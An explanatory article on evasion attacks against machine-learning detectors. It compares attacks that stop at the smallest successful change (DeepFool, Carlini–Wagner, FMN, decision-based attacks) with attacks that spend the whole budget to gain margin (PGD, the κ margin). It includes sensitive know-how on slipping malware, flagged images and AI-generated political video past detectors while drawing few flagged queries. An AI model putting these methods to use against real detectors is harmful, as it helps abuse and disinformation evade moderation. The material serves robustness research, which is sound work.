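# Stopping at First Evasion or Spending the Full Budget: How Far Attackers Push Inputs Past a Detector

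## Detectors, boundaries and perturbation budgets

A machine-learning detector flags some inputs and lets others through, for example to separate spam from ordinary mail, malware from harmless files, or generated video from real footage. An evasion attack alters an input that the detector would flag until the detector lets it through, while keeping it useful to the attacker, so spam must still sell something and malware must still run. Researchers have published such attacks since 2004, first against spam filters and later, in far greater numbers, against neural networks that classify images.

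Some attackers stop altering an input as soon as it evades the detector, while others use the rest of their perturbation budget to push it deeper into the region the detector accepts. This choice affects whether the input still gets through after the defender updates the detector, how easily the defender can spot it, and what the defender gains by training on it.

### From score to decision

Most detectors compute a score for each input and compare it with a threshold τ. *CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example, Tau-Anchor, which detects AI-generated political video. A neural network called the encoder turns each of 11 frames into a list of numbers called an embedding. The detector averages the embeddings and takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the result to get the clip's score. It flags the clip when the score reaches τ.

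The inputs whose score equals τ form the detection boundary, so changing τ moves the boundary even if the model stays the same. The choice of τ depends partly on how many false alarms are acceptable. Cakiroglu and colleagues aim for a threshold at which the detector wrongly flags 5% of real clips, but such thresholds transfer poorly to other kinds of video. Published detectors tuned to that target on general video flagged 10.6% to 15.1% of the real political footage.

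Whoever uploads a clip controls its pixels, and small changes to them can be enough to evade a detector. In the same tests, changing each pixel by at most 1 gray level, on a scale from 0 to 255, hid nearly every generated clip from the detectors not built to resist attacks.

Image classifiers choose among many classes, so evading one means getting it to assign a wrong label. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) reduces this to the two-way case by subtracting the true class's score from the highest score among the wrong classes. The decision boundary is where this difference is zero.

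### Change, computation and queries

One of the three limits on an attacker is the perturbation budget ε, which caps the size of the change to the input, as measured by a norm. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) describes what each common norm favours. L0 counts the altered features, so it favours few changes of any magnitude. L1 adds up the absolute changes and favours few, small ones. L2 is ordinary straight-line length and favours small changes spread over more features. L∞ measures only the largest change to any feature, so it favours an even spread. The gray-level limit above is an L∞ budget, a popular choice for images because, as *Security Matters* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2018) points out, it does not depend on the resolution.

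For files and emails, a norm rarely captures all the limits on an attacker, so the budget also includes a list of permitted changes. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, note that an attacker cannot feasibly remove content from a malicious PDF, and that adding content may change several features at once.

An attack's computation budget is separate from its perturbation budget, ε. A gradient-based attack repeatedly computes which small change would lower the score fastest and makes that change. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of 102 attack implementations, measures computation in forward passes, which compute the score, and backward passes, which compute the gradient. Counting steps would be unfair because some attacks need more passes per step and others restart several times. An attack can also run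 out of computation with most of ε unused. In *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (2026), the success rate rose from 19.91% to 92.99% when the number of steps increased from 10 to 50, with the permitted change fixed at 0.2. This is probably because ten steps of size 0.005 can change a feature by at most 0.05, a quarter of the limit.

Queries are inputs that the attacker submits to the real detector to see how it responds. Cinà and colleagues also use the word for forward and backward passes, which can mislead, because the defender can count real queries but not passes through a copy on the attacker's own machine. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that a flagged query hurts the attacker far more than an accepted one, since it can lead to throttling or a suspended account. In the existing attacks they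 measured, the detector flagged half or more of the queries. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, reply that accepted queries also add up once they run into the millions, and they minimise a weighted total of both kinds.

### The smallest change and the largest margin

Write x for the original input, δ for the change, and s for the score. An attacker who wants to alter the input as little as possible solves

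$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(x+\delta)\le\tau .$$

An attacker who wants to get as far past the threshold as the perturbation budget allows solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ \tau-s(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon .$$

In both problems, x + δ must remain a valid input, such as an image with pixel values in range. The margin, τ − s(x + δ), is how far the altered input's score lies past the threshold on the accepted side. A minimum-distance attack, which addresses the upper problem, needs no margin. A maximum-confidence attack, which addresses the lower one, gains from using more of the budget ε as long as further change lowers the score. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) draw the contrast in these terms in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, and Cinà and colleagues treat the two as ends of one trade-off between a small change and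 a confident error.

When solved exactly, the two problems give the same answer on whether an input can evade within ε. The smallest evasive change fits the budget if and only if the largest margin within the budget is zero or more. The two problems differ in the altered input that the attacker ends up with.

The formulations come from different research questions. Biggio and colleagues (2013) attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. They observed that an input just across the boundary would evade detection, but that a slight adjustment of the threshold would catch it, so they lowered the score as far as they could within a maximum distance. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, instead wanted to understand what image networks learn, and looked for the smallest L2 change that would produce a chosen wrong label. According to Biggio and Roli,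 Szegedy's team expected visible alterations to the pictured objects but found almost imperceptible ones.

That surprise made minimal change part of the popular idea of an adversarial example, an input altered to fool a model. Biggio and Roli call this a misconception where security is concerned. But they are defending their own 2013 formulation, and the history they tell includes security research that also sought minimal changes. The spam research of 2004 to 2006 tried to alter as few words as possible so that the message stayed readable.

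### A linear example

A detector with two features might compute the score s(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ and flag any input that scores above a threshold of 0. The input (2, 1) scores 10, so the detector flags it.

The weights (3, 4) have length √(3² + 4²) = 5. Moving the input one unit in L2 distance, in the direction opposite the weights, lowers the score by 5, the most any one-unit move can. The boundary is therefore 10/5 = 2 away. Suppose the attacker has a perturbation budget of 3.

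| Attack | Altered input | Size of change | Score | Margin | Distance past the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that evades | (0.8, −0.6) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight towards the boundary in steps of 0.75, halting on success | (0.65, −0.8) | 2.25 | −1.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Second feature only, in steps of 0.5, halting on success | (2, −1.5) | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole budget, straight towards the boundary | (0.2, −1.4) | 3 | −5 | 5 | 1 |

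The nearest evasive point is at distance 2. The deepest one within the budget has a score of −5 and lies 1 unit past the boundary. The two early-stopped attacks, which halt on success, each return the first evasive point on their own path. One overshoots slightly because its steps are coarse. The other lands exactly on the boundary but changes the input by 2.5 instead of 2 because it took a poor direction. A margin near zero therefore doesn't prove that the attacker found the smallest change. Stopping early mostly saves computation, but it sometimes weakens the attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on more complex models, attacks that are fast because they stop early succeed less often and end up further from the best known solutions.

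Distances also depend on the norm, so a value of ε means little without it. Under L∞ both features can change by the full budget at once, so each unit of budget lowers the score by 3 + 4 = 7 and the boundary is 10/7 ≈ 1.43 away. Under L1 the attacker does best to put the whole change into the feature with the larger weight, and the boundary is 10/4 = 2.5 away.

### Why margin and distance part ways in a network

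In the linear detector the score falls by 5 per unit of distance, before the boundary and after it, so along the straight path a margin of 5 always means 1 unit past. For a weight vector w, the largest margin within a sufficient L2 budget is

$$\|w\|\left(\varepsilon-\frac{s(x)-\tau}{\|w\|}\right),$$

which here gives 5 × (3 − 2) = 5. Even in this simple case the raw margin depends on scale. Multiply both weights by ten and the boundary stays where it was, but the whole-budget attack now has a margin of 50.

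With a neural network, the margin an attacker gains per unit of change to the input varies. Biggio and colleagues derive the gradients for linear detectors, where the gradient is w everywhere, and for neural networks, where it changes with the input. A network's score may fall steeply just past the boundary, so that a small further change gives a large margin, or it may flatten out, so that even a large change adds almost none. The steepest direction can also change along the way, and the point with the largest margin within ε may not lie on the line from the original input through the nearest evasive point. An attacker can seldom be sure of having found either point. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledge that the smallest change may not be unique and is hard to compute exactly, so they approximate it. Searches for the largest margin can likewise get stuck in a local minimum of the score.

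Where a detector's last step is a weighted sum of the embedding, as in Tau-Anchor, the linear arithmetic is exact for distances in the embedding along the weight direction. But the attacker's budget limits changes to pixels, which the encoder turns into changes in the embedding. How far the embedding moves for a given pixel change varies between detectors. In CivicBench, Cakiroglu and colleagues measured how far an attack of 1 gray level moves a clip's embedding towards the threshold, and used this to estimate how many gray levels would flip the decision. The median estimate was 0.08 for a detector called STREAM and 5.3 to 8.4 for detectors built on an encoder already trained on attacked images.

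On that more robust encoder, raising the budget from 1 to 4 gray levels moved the embedding 3.8 to 4.4 times as far, close to the factor of 4 that a linear model would give. A linear model can therefore be a fair local approximation of a network at small budgets. How far the embedding moves per gray level still has to be measured with an attack, and because the attack may miss the worst case, the result is a lower bound on how far the embedding can move.

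### What the attacker knows

So far we have assumed that the attacker can compute s at will, as a white-box attacker can. Demontis and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A black-box attacker cannot look inside the model, but authors disagree about what information is still available. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), which studies cybersecurity classifiers, defines a black-box attacker as one who sees predictions or their probabilities. In Demontis and colleagues' definition, the attacker knows which features the detector uses but is not allowed to query it. Biggio and Roli add that an attacker who knows nothing about the detector is unrealistic. An attacker needs at least a rough idea of what the detector examines, since padding malware with code that never executes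 has no effect on a detector that monitors running programs.

An attacker without access to the real detector can train a surrogate on similar data and craft an input that evades it. If the input also evades the real detector, the attack has transferred. Szegedy and colleagues saw this happen between networks trained on separate sets of digit images. The attacker knows the input's margin on the surrogate but can only guess its margin on the real detector, which is the usual argument for pushing well past the surrogate's boundary.

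An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs after studying the particular defence. An attack can be white-box towards the classifier without being adaptive, because the attacker may know the model but not the defence around it. *Keep It Real* (2025), which covers defences that compress images to remove an attacker's changes, distinguishes between attackers who are unaware of the defence, those who can run it but cannot compute gradients through it, and those with complete access. Suppose the defender adds a filter that rejects inputs too close to the boundary. An attacker who has every weight of the classifier but doesn't know about the filter may stop at the first evasive point and get caught. Knowing about the filter lets the attacker choose how far past the boundary to push the input.

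## Attacks that look for the smallest successful change

For a linear detector with a threshold of 0, dividing an input's score by the length of the weight vector gives its distance to the boundary. No such formula exists for a neural network, so minimum-distance attacks search for the smallest change in steps. They differ most in what they do after the first success. Some stop, while others move the altered input back towards the original.

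### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treat the network at every step as if it were linear. With the threshold at 0, the attack computes the score and its gradient ∇s at the current point xᵢ, then makes the move

$$r_i=-\frac{s(x_i)}{\|\nabla s(x_i)\|_2^2}\,\nabla s(x_i),$$

which is the shortest route to where the linear approximation reaches zero. In the linear example the score is 10 and the gradient is (3, 4), with a squared length of 25. The move is therefore −(10/25) × (3, 4) = (−1.2, −1.6), and a single step lands on (0.8, −0.6), the nearest evasive point. A network's true score usually differs from the approximation, so the attack may have to recompute the gradient and step again. It stops as soon as the decision changes.

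Such steps tend to end on the boundary rather than beyond it. DeepFool therefore multiplies the total change by 1.02 at the end. In the linear example, this lengthens the change from 2 to 2.04 and lowers the score from 0 to −0.2.

When there are many classes, DeepFool has to choose which boundary to cross. For each wrong class, it divides the gap between that class's score and the original class's score by the length of the gap's gradient. It then moves the input toward the class with the smallest quotient, which may not have the second-highest score.

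In tests on image classifiers, DeepFool usually succeeded in fewer than three steps. For GoogLeNet, which sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, the L2 length of the change averaged 0.19% of the image's. On a network for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, DeepFool's changes were slightly smaller than those from the method of Szegedy and colleagues (2.3% against 2.4%). DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image, while the older method took more than 50. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call DeepFool greedy and don't guarantee that it finds the smallest possible change, though they thought its results came close.

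### Why the first crossing may be far from the nearest one

Suppose a detector with one feature computes the score 1 − x² and flags positive scores. An input at x = 0.25 scores 0.9375, and the nearest boundary point, x = 1, is 0.75 away. But the slope at the input is only −0.5, so the linear approximation puts the boundary 0.9375/0.5 = 1.875 away. DeepFool therefore moves the input to x = 2.125, where it evades the detector, and stops. Even before the extra 2%, the change is 2.5 times as large as necessary, and the score of about −3.5 is well past the threshold.

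DeepFool tries to find the smallest change that causes a misclassification, but it stops at the first one it finds. Stopping there saves computation, but the result may be far from the nearest boundary point.

In the example, trying a few points on the way back to x = 0.25 would have found the boundary at x = 1. In a network with thousands of inputs, going straight back isn't enough, because a nearer boundary point may lie in another direction. The attack has to adjust the direction of the change while making it smaller.

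### The Carlini–Wagner attack

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, put both aims into one quantity to minimise. For the L2 norm it is

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2+c\,f(x+\delta),\qquad f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z_i(x')-Z_t(x'),\,-\kappa\Big).$$

Here t is the wrong class the attacker wants, and Zᵢ is the network's raw score for class i, before conversion to probabilities. With the confidence parameter κ at 0, the penalty f is positive while any other class outscores t, and zero otherwise. Once f reaches zero, the minimisation reduces only the size of the change, moving the input back towards the original until the penalty becomes positive again. A larger κ also requires t to outscore the other classes by a margin, which suits attackers who want more than the smallest successful change.

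The constant c sets the weight given to evasion relative to the size of the change. For the two-feature linear detector, f equals the score while the score is positive. For a change of length d straight towards the boundary, the attack therefore minimises d² + c(10 − 5d), which is smallest at d = 2.5c. With c = 0.4, the attack moves the input 1 unit and fails, because the score is still 5. With c = 0.8, it moves the input exactly 2 units, to the boundary. Larger values of c give the same exact solution, because moving past the boundary makes the change larger without reducing f.

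Gradient descent seldom finds the exact solution in a network, and a large c does harm because it makes the first steps move quickly towards class t with little weight on distance, which later steps may never correct. On a network for handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but the larger values produced larger changes. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c that works by repeatedly halving the range of candidates and rerunning the whole minimisation for each value they try. In 70% of cases the result was within 5% of what the best c would have given, and in 98% it was within 30%.

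They use raw scores because probabilities barely change near the original image. With one penalty computed from probabilities, the gradient was about 500,000 times larger at the nearest adversarial example than at the start, so no single value of c could work along the whole path.

The Carlini–Wagner attack found much smaller successful changes than DeepFool did. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly, the average L2 change was 0.32, against 0.91 for DeepFool. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.17 against 0.85, and on digits 1.36 against 2.11. Carlini and Wagner wrote their own version of DeepFool, which may have put DeepFool at a disadvantage. But DeepFool also had an advantage on ImageNet, because it could aim for any class, while the Carlini–Wagner figure comes from the easiest of 100 randomly chosen classes. The Carlini–Wagner attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower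 than earlier L2 attacks.

The minimisation works with continuous values, but pixels take whole gray levels, so the result has to be rounded. When the change is this small, rounding can push the image back across the boundary. Carlini and Wagner fix such cases by searching among neighbouring valid images. Attacks that alter pixels by 10% rarely need this step.

### Shrinking and growing the permitted change

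Rerunning the minimisation for every c is wasteful. In 2021, Pintor, Roli and colleagues, in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, dropped the constant and adjusted the permitted size of the change directly. Their attack keeps a current radius ε. In each round it takes one gradient step to favour a wrong class as strongly as possible, then pulls the result back inside the radius if it has gone too far. It then updates the radius:

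$$\varepsilon_k=\begin{cases}\varepsilon_{k-1}(1-\gamma_k) & \text{if the input evades}\\ \varepsilon_{k-1}(1+\gamma_k) & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

Until the first success, the attack sets the radius with the same linear estimate of the distance to the boundary that DeepFool uses. After a success, the new radius may not exceed the smallest successful change so far. The fraction γ falls over the run, from 0.05 or 0.3 in the experiments to 0.0001, so the radius swings less and less around the boundary.

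In the linear example, where the boundary is 2 away, suppose the attack has found a successful change of size 2.25 and γ is 0.1. The radius shrinks to 2.025, which still allows evasion, and then to 1.82, which doesn't. If γ has meanwhile dropped to 0.05, two failures raise the radius to 1.91 and then to 2.01, where the input evades again with a smaller change than before. Each round takes a single step of a maximum-confidence attack, and adjusting the radius between rounds lets the attack search for the smallest successful change.

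Pintor and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 digits and 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, against seven networks, six of them with defences. Every attack in the comparison got at least 1,000 forward passes. On one defended CIFAR-10 network, their attack's median L1 change was 3.04, compared with 3.75 for the best competing attack. Its L2 change was only slightly smaller, 0.61 against 0.63, and under L∞ the two best attacks tied. On one of the digit networks, an older L2 attack found clearly smaller changes, 0.79 against 0.94.

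Those figures come from choosing each attack's settings separately for every image, which few testers would do. With individual settings, the new attack and its only L0 rival both altered a median of 8 features on the same CIFAR-10 network. With one setting for the whole dataset, the new attack altered 11 and the rival altered 28, so much of the new attack's advantage was that it is harder to misconfigure. It also often came within 10% of its final result after half or a fifth as many passes as its rivals, although some L2 and L∞ attacks were faster on particular networks.

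The results of these attacks still depend on their settings. In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) made the attack's parts interchangeable. For each network, they tried up to 12 combinations of the function to minimise, the rule for turning gradients into steps and the schedule for step sizes, and tuned each combination with 32 trial runs. They then measured robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack within a stated budget. On all 12 networks tested, robust accuracy was 2 to 4 percentage points lower under the best tuned version than under the original attack. On one CIFAR-10 network, it fell from 63.5% to 59.6% at a budget of 8 gray levels.

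Mura and colleagues also report beating APGD, a standard maximum-confidence attack, on seven of nine CIFAR-10 networks. That count uses the best result from three tuned versions. The version that ranked first in tuning beat APGD on four of the nine networks, tied on one and lost on four, with differences mostly under one percentage point. It also beat APGD on all three ImageNet networks.

A single run of such an attack also gives a distance for every image, and so a success rate for every budget. To get distances from APGD, Mura and colleagues had to run it repeatedly with different budgets. Five runs on 128 images took 18 seconds and gave a median distance of 0.054, while the tuned attack took 5 seconds and gave 0.053. But tuning a single combination had taken 263 seconds on a batch of that size, so tuning saves time only if a tester reuses the settings many times.

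The more recent *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) proposes testing robustness with ensembles of minimum-norm attacks. Any successful change is at least as large as the true minimum, so the smallest change found by several attacks is at least as close to that minimum as the result of any one of them. *Adversarial Frontiers* also uses a target class only to guide the search, so a run aimed at one wrong class still counts as a success if it reaches another.

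### Starting on the far side

All these attacks need gradients. An attacker who sees only whether the detector flags an input has no gradient to follow, and small changes to the original all get the same result. Decision-based attacks therefore often start from an input that the detector already accepts. The first of them, the Boundary Attack, starts from an ordinary image of another class, which evades the detector but looks nothing like the image the attacker wants to get through.

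Debenedetti and colleagues describe a pattern that most decision-based attacks share. The attack finds the boundary along the line between the original and an accepted input, usually by binary search. It then tries small random variations to find which directions lead to a part of the boundary closer to the original, moves that way, and repeats. Each round produces an input that evades with a smaller change.

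If a decision-based attack stops early, its change is still larger than necessary because it has not finished working back toward the original. By contrast, a gradient attack that starts from the original and stops at its first success avoids the further change needed to evade the detector by a wider margin. The Boundary Attack, which is decision-based, needed over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably, and later methods needed between a tenth and a thousandth as many.

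Some attacks shrink the change quickly at first and then stall. RayS, an L∞ attack, changes every pixel by the same amount and only decides, block by block, whether to brighten or darken. On ImageNet it needed a median of 328 queries to reduce the change to 8 gray levels, while HopSkipJump, which estimates a direction from many random variations, needed 3,591. But RayS fails to find very small changes, and with enough queries HopSkipJump finds smaller ones than RayS does.

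### What it costs to keep going

Because a flagged query can get an account suspended, Debenedetti and colleagues count flagged queries separately and write the cost of an attack as

$$Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0+Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}},$$

where c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged the additional cost of a flagged one. From the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, they estimate that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an accepted one. This is an educated guess, as they say themselves, since platforms reveal little about their filters.

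An attacker searching for the smallest change has to test inputs on both sides of the detector's boundary. If the boundary is roughly flat nearby, half the random variations around a boundary point fall on the flagged side. In tests on ImageNet, where the original class stood in for forbidden content, the share of queries flagged ranged from 50% for HopSkipJump under L∞ to 84% for the Boundary Attack, with RayS at 74%. To reach a median L2 distance of 10, HopSkipJump made 1,752 queries, 953 of them flagged. If each query counts as 1 and each flag adds a penalty of 1,000, the flags account for 99.8% of the total.

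An attacker can trigger fewer flags by approaching the boundary only from the accepted side, in small steps, and stopping at the first flag. Debenedetti and colleagues compare this to finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall when only one egg is available. Repeatedly halving the range of floors takes fewer drops but breaks more eggs, which correspond to flagged inputs. They rebuilt several attacks on this principle and tested them on ImageNet and two tasks with a forbidden category, using 500 images for each task.

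Making more queries to draw fewer flags was worthwhile for RayS. The modified attack drew 103 to 181 flags on the way to a change of 8 gray levels, less than half as many as the original, while making two to three and a half times as many queries overall. In a test on 200 pictures against a commercial detector of sexual images, it drew 79 flags, compared with 172 for the original. The changes in that test were much larger, with a median of 32 gray levels, probably partly because a real service accepts only whole gray levels, so the attack cannot measure small improvements.

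For L2 attacks, the best modified version of HopSkipJump cut flags by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 but multiplied total queries by at least 350. On the ImageNet figures, a flag would have to cost roughly 3,300 times as much as an accepted query before the modified attack lowered the attacker's total cost. That is within the estimated range of 1,000 to 10,000, but nobody outside the platforms knows the actual ratio. Salmani and colleagues' objection that accepted queries add up applies fully here.

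Flagged queries are worse for an attacker than ordinary ones, which affects whether a further improvement is worthwhile. A decision-based attacker who starts from an accepted input has already evaded the detector, so any later flags are incurred only to make the change smaller. If the current change is tolerable, continuing makes no sense. An attacker who can see scores usually starts from the original input and collects flags until the first crossing. After that, moving deeper into the accepted region should take only ordinary queries, while moving back towards the boundary risks more flags. This attacker therefore has a reason to prefer a larger margin to a smaller change, even if the margin itself brings no benefit.

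None of this applies to work on a surrogate, which produces no flags. But Debenedetti and colleagues note that these attacks succeed less often because they aren't fitted to the real detector.

### Who benefits from a small change

Looking for a small change is worthwhile if a large one would spoil the input or reveal the tampering. Someone altering a photograph, for instance, may want it to look the same to people. But a tolerable change can be much larger than the smallest one that succeeds. In the test on the commercial detector, the changes of 32 gray levels were noticeable, but the pictures still showed the same content. An uploader who only wants the content to get past the detector might well accept that.

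Keeping changes to a minimum can also save effort when each one takes work, for example when someone has to rewrite a text by hand or check after each edit that a program still runs. The size of a change should then be measured by the attacker's effort, which L2 or L∞ distance may reflect poorly. One change to a critical part of a program can do more damage than changing thousands of bytes that the program never reads.

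The difference is clearest with malware. Carlini and Wagner observe that an attacker who slightly modifies a malicious file so that it stays malicious but looks benign to the classifier has entirely defeated the classifier. This would also be true if the modifications were extensive, because the victim never sees the original file to compare with the altered one. If the attacker can easily add harmless content and the program still works, removing it to get closer to the boundary gains nothing and leaves the file exposed to a slightly stricter threshold.

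## Attacks that spend the whole budget to gain margin

Projected gradient descent is the usual way to gain as much margin as a perturbation budget ε allows. It alternates between a step that lowers the detector's score and a correction that keeps the total change within ε.

### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each round of the attack under an L∞ budget as

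$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y))\big).$$

The loss L measures how badly the model does on the correct label y, so the attack tries to raise it. The gradient shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount α. The projection Π then returns any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to that limit. An older and quicker attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε.

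Under an L2 budget, the attack can step along the gradient itself, and the projection shortens the total change to ε whenever it exceeds ε. In the linear example, with the input (2, 1), a budget of 3 and steps of 0.75, an early-stopped attack stops after three steps, at a score of −1.25. Projected gradient descent takes a fourth step, which uses the rest of the budget and lowers the score to −5. A fifth step would bring the change to 3.75, but the projection shortens it back to 3, so the input stays where it was after the fourth.

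An attack that has taken a poor route can still gain margin after using up its budget. Suppose it has spent all 3 units on the second feature and reached (2, −2), where the score is −2. The next step leads to (1.55, −2.6), which is a total change of about 3.63 from the original input. Shortening that change to 3 gives roughly (1.63, −1.98), where the score is −3.02, so the margin has grown by half within the same budget. Further rounds move the input along the edge of the budget towards (0.2, −1.4), where the margin reaches its maximum of 5.

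Against a neural network, the attack is not guaranteed to find the input with the highest loss within the budget. Mądry and colleagues therefore ran it from many random starting points within the budget, on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. The loss rose fairly steadily and levelled off after a few steps. They used 100,000 starting points for each of five images, and the final losses for each image clustered tightly, without outliers.

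The runs nevertheless ended at inputs about as far apart as random points within the budget. The loss was lower halfway between two of these inputs, but still well above the loss at a random point. So an attacker could end up at many separate points, all about equally good. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but they can't rule out isolated points with a much higher loss.

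They also found that, as the budget grew, the attack's total change was less and less related to the gradient at the original image. Extending the first successful change in a straight line may therefore waste part of a large budget. On networks they had trained on attacked images, the final losses were much lower, so the attacker gained less from the same budget.

### A higher loss, a larger margin and a greater distance

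The attack also depends on which loss it raises. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct label. For a two-class detector that turns its score into a probability in the standard way, an input with margin m has the loss

$$L=\log(1+e^{m}).$$

The cross-entropy loss L rises whenever the margin m rises, so maximising either one leads to the same input. But their gradients differ in size, because the slope of L with respect to m is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Well past the boundary, the slope is close to 1, so the gradient can still guide the attack towards a larger margin. For an input that the detector flags confidently, with m = −20, the slope is about 0.000000002.

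Taking the sign of the gradient removes this problem unless the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Carlini and Wagner found such rounding with defensive distillation, a training method that had appeared to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. As a side effect, the method makes a network's raw scores, or logits, much larger. The sum of their absolute values averaged 482 on a distilled network and 5.8 on an ordinary one. This made the probabilities so extreme that most gradients were rounded to zero, and several attacks stalled even though evasive inputs existed nearby.

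A logit-margin loss avoids this by subtracting the correct class's raw score from the highest raw score among the wrong classes, so its slope with respect to the margin is always 1. With a loss of this kind, Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image they tried against distilled networks. Scaling the raw scores down before computing cross-entropy made the attack of Szegedy and colleagues work again. It didn't do the same for the fast gradient sign method, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

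With more than two classes, cross-entropy and logit-margin losses can also rank inputs differently. Suppose a ten-class network gives the correct class a raw score of 0 and every wrong class −0.1. The network labels this input correctly, but the cross-entropy is 2.21. On a second input, the correct class again scores 0, one wrong class scores 1.5, and the other eight score −5. The network clearly mislabels this input, yet the cross-entropy is only 1.71. An attack that raises cross-entropy would therefore favor the first input, which doesn't evade. A logit-margin loss is −0.1 for the first input and 1.5 for the second, so it ranks the evading input higher, as an attacker wants.

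In Carlini and Wagner's comparison on handwritten digits, attacks aimed at randomly chosen wrong classes needed an average L2 change of 4.35 with cross-entropy and 3.47 with the logit margin. Both versions of the attack always succeeded. The comparison measured how small a change each loss could find, so it is only indirect evidence about the margin each would reach within a fixed budget.

Neither loss measures distance to the boundary. Distillation made the raw scores about 83 times as large, but the average L2 change needed to move an original image across the boundary into a randomly chosen wrong class rose only from 1.76 to 2.2 on digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. A large margin on the accepted side of such a network's boundary may likewise reflect little more than the scale of its scores.

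Even within a single detector, where all scores share a scale, margin and distance to the boundary can rank inputs differently. For example, a detector with one feature might accept inputs in two regions. One is a narrow pocket between 1 and 1.2, where the score drops to −10 in the middle. The other is everything above 3, where the score stays at −1. An input at 1.1 has a margin of 10, but moving it by just over 0.1 would get it flagged. An input at 5 has a margin of 1 but is 2 units from the boundary. An attack that maximises margin would move the input into the pocket if both regions were within its budget. The wide region may be the better choice if the attacker expects small disturbances to the input, such as compression.

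### κ as a choice of margin

The Carlini–Wagner attack can gain margin without a fixed perturbation budget. Its confidence parameter κ sets how far the target class's score must exceed every other class's score. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, describes κ as the minimum robustness the attacker wants the altered input to have. According to the review, any slight further change may undo the evasion when κ is 0.

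In the linear example, the smallest change that reaches a margin of κ has length

$$\frac{10+\kappa}{5}=2+\frac{\kappa}{5}.$$

With κ = 0 the attack moves the input 2 units, to the boundary. With κ = 2.5 it moves the input 2.5 units, and with κ = 5 it moves it 3 units, to the same point as the whole-budget attack. The constant c, which weights evasion against the size of the change, must also rise, from at least 0.8 for κ = 0 to at least 1.2 for κ = 5. An attacker can therefore gradually turn a minimum-distance attack into a maximum-confidence one by raising κ until the change is as large as they can tolerate.

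Fixing ε limits how much each input changes but lets the margin vary, while fixing κ does the opposite. Suppose a second input scores 14 on the same detector, which puts it 2.8 units from the boundary. With a budget of ε = 3, it evades with a margin of 1. With κ = 5, it gets the full margin of 5, but the change grows to 3.8. A photograph that must look untouched calls for a fixed ε. For an attacker who mainly fears a stricter threshold, κ is the more direct control.

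Margins depend on the scale of the raw scores, so a κ of 5 that is substantial on an ordinary network is trivial on a distilled one. Converting the margin into a probability doesn't help much, because the probability soon approaches 100%. In a two-class model, a margin of 5 corresponds to 99.3% and a margin of 10 to 99.995%. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports almost 100% confidence in the wrong class at a κ of about 10. Two evasive inputs can therefore both receive nearly 100% confidence even when one has several times the margin of the other.

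Carlini and Wagner kept κ at 0 in their main tests, where they wanted the smallest changes. Attackers usually raise it because high-margin inputs are more likely to work on other models. A very high κ can also make an attack easier to detect. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) proposes identifying over-optimised inputs by their unusual raw scores.

### Scores in regions without training data

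The attack that Biggio and colleagues published in 2013 was already a form of projected gradient descent. Each step moved the input a fixed distance in the direction that lowered the detector's score fastest. If the total change exceeded the maximum, the attack projected the input back within that limit. It stopped when a step brought too little improvement, even if the input had begun to evade the detector long before.

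Biggio and colleagues saw a weakness in following the score alone. Gradient descent can easily end up in regions with few or no training examples, because the score doesn't show how much data lies nearby. As Biggio and Roli explain, a model can assign such a region to either class with hardly any effect on its training loss, so the score there depends largely on how the model happens to extend the pattern it has learned.

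That can hurt the attacker in two ways. The score may flatten out while it is still positive, leaving the attack stuck without an evasion. Or the input may evade the attacker's surrogate by a large margin in a region where the real detector, trained on different data, gives a quite different score. An attacker with the real detector's exact parameters doesn't have this second problem, because the attack computes the same score the detector uses. For that attacker, the lack of data matters only if the defender changes the model.

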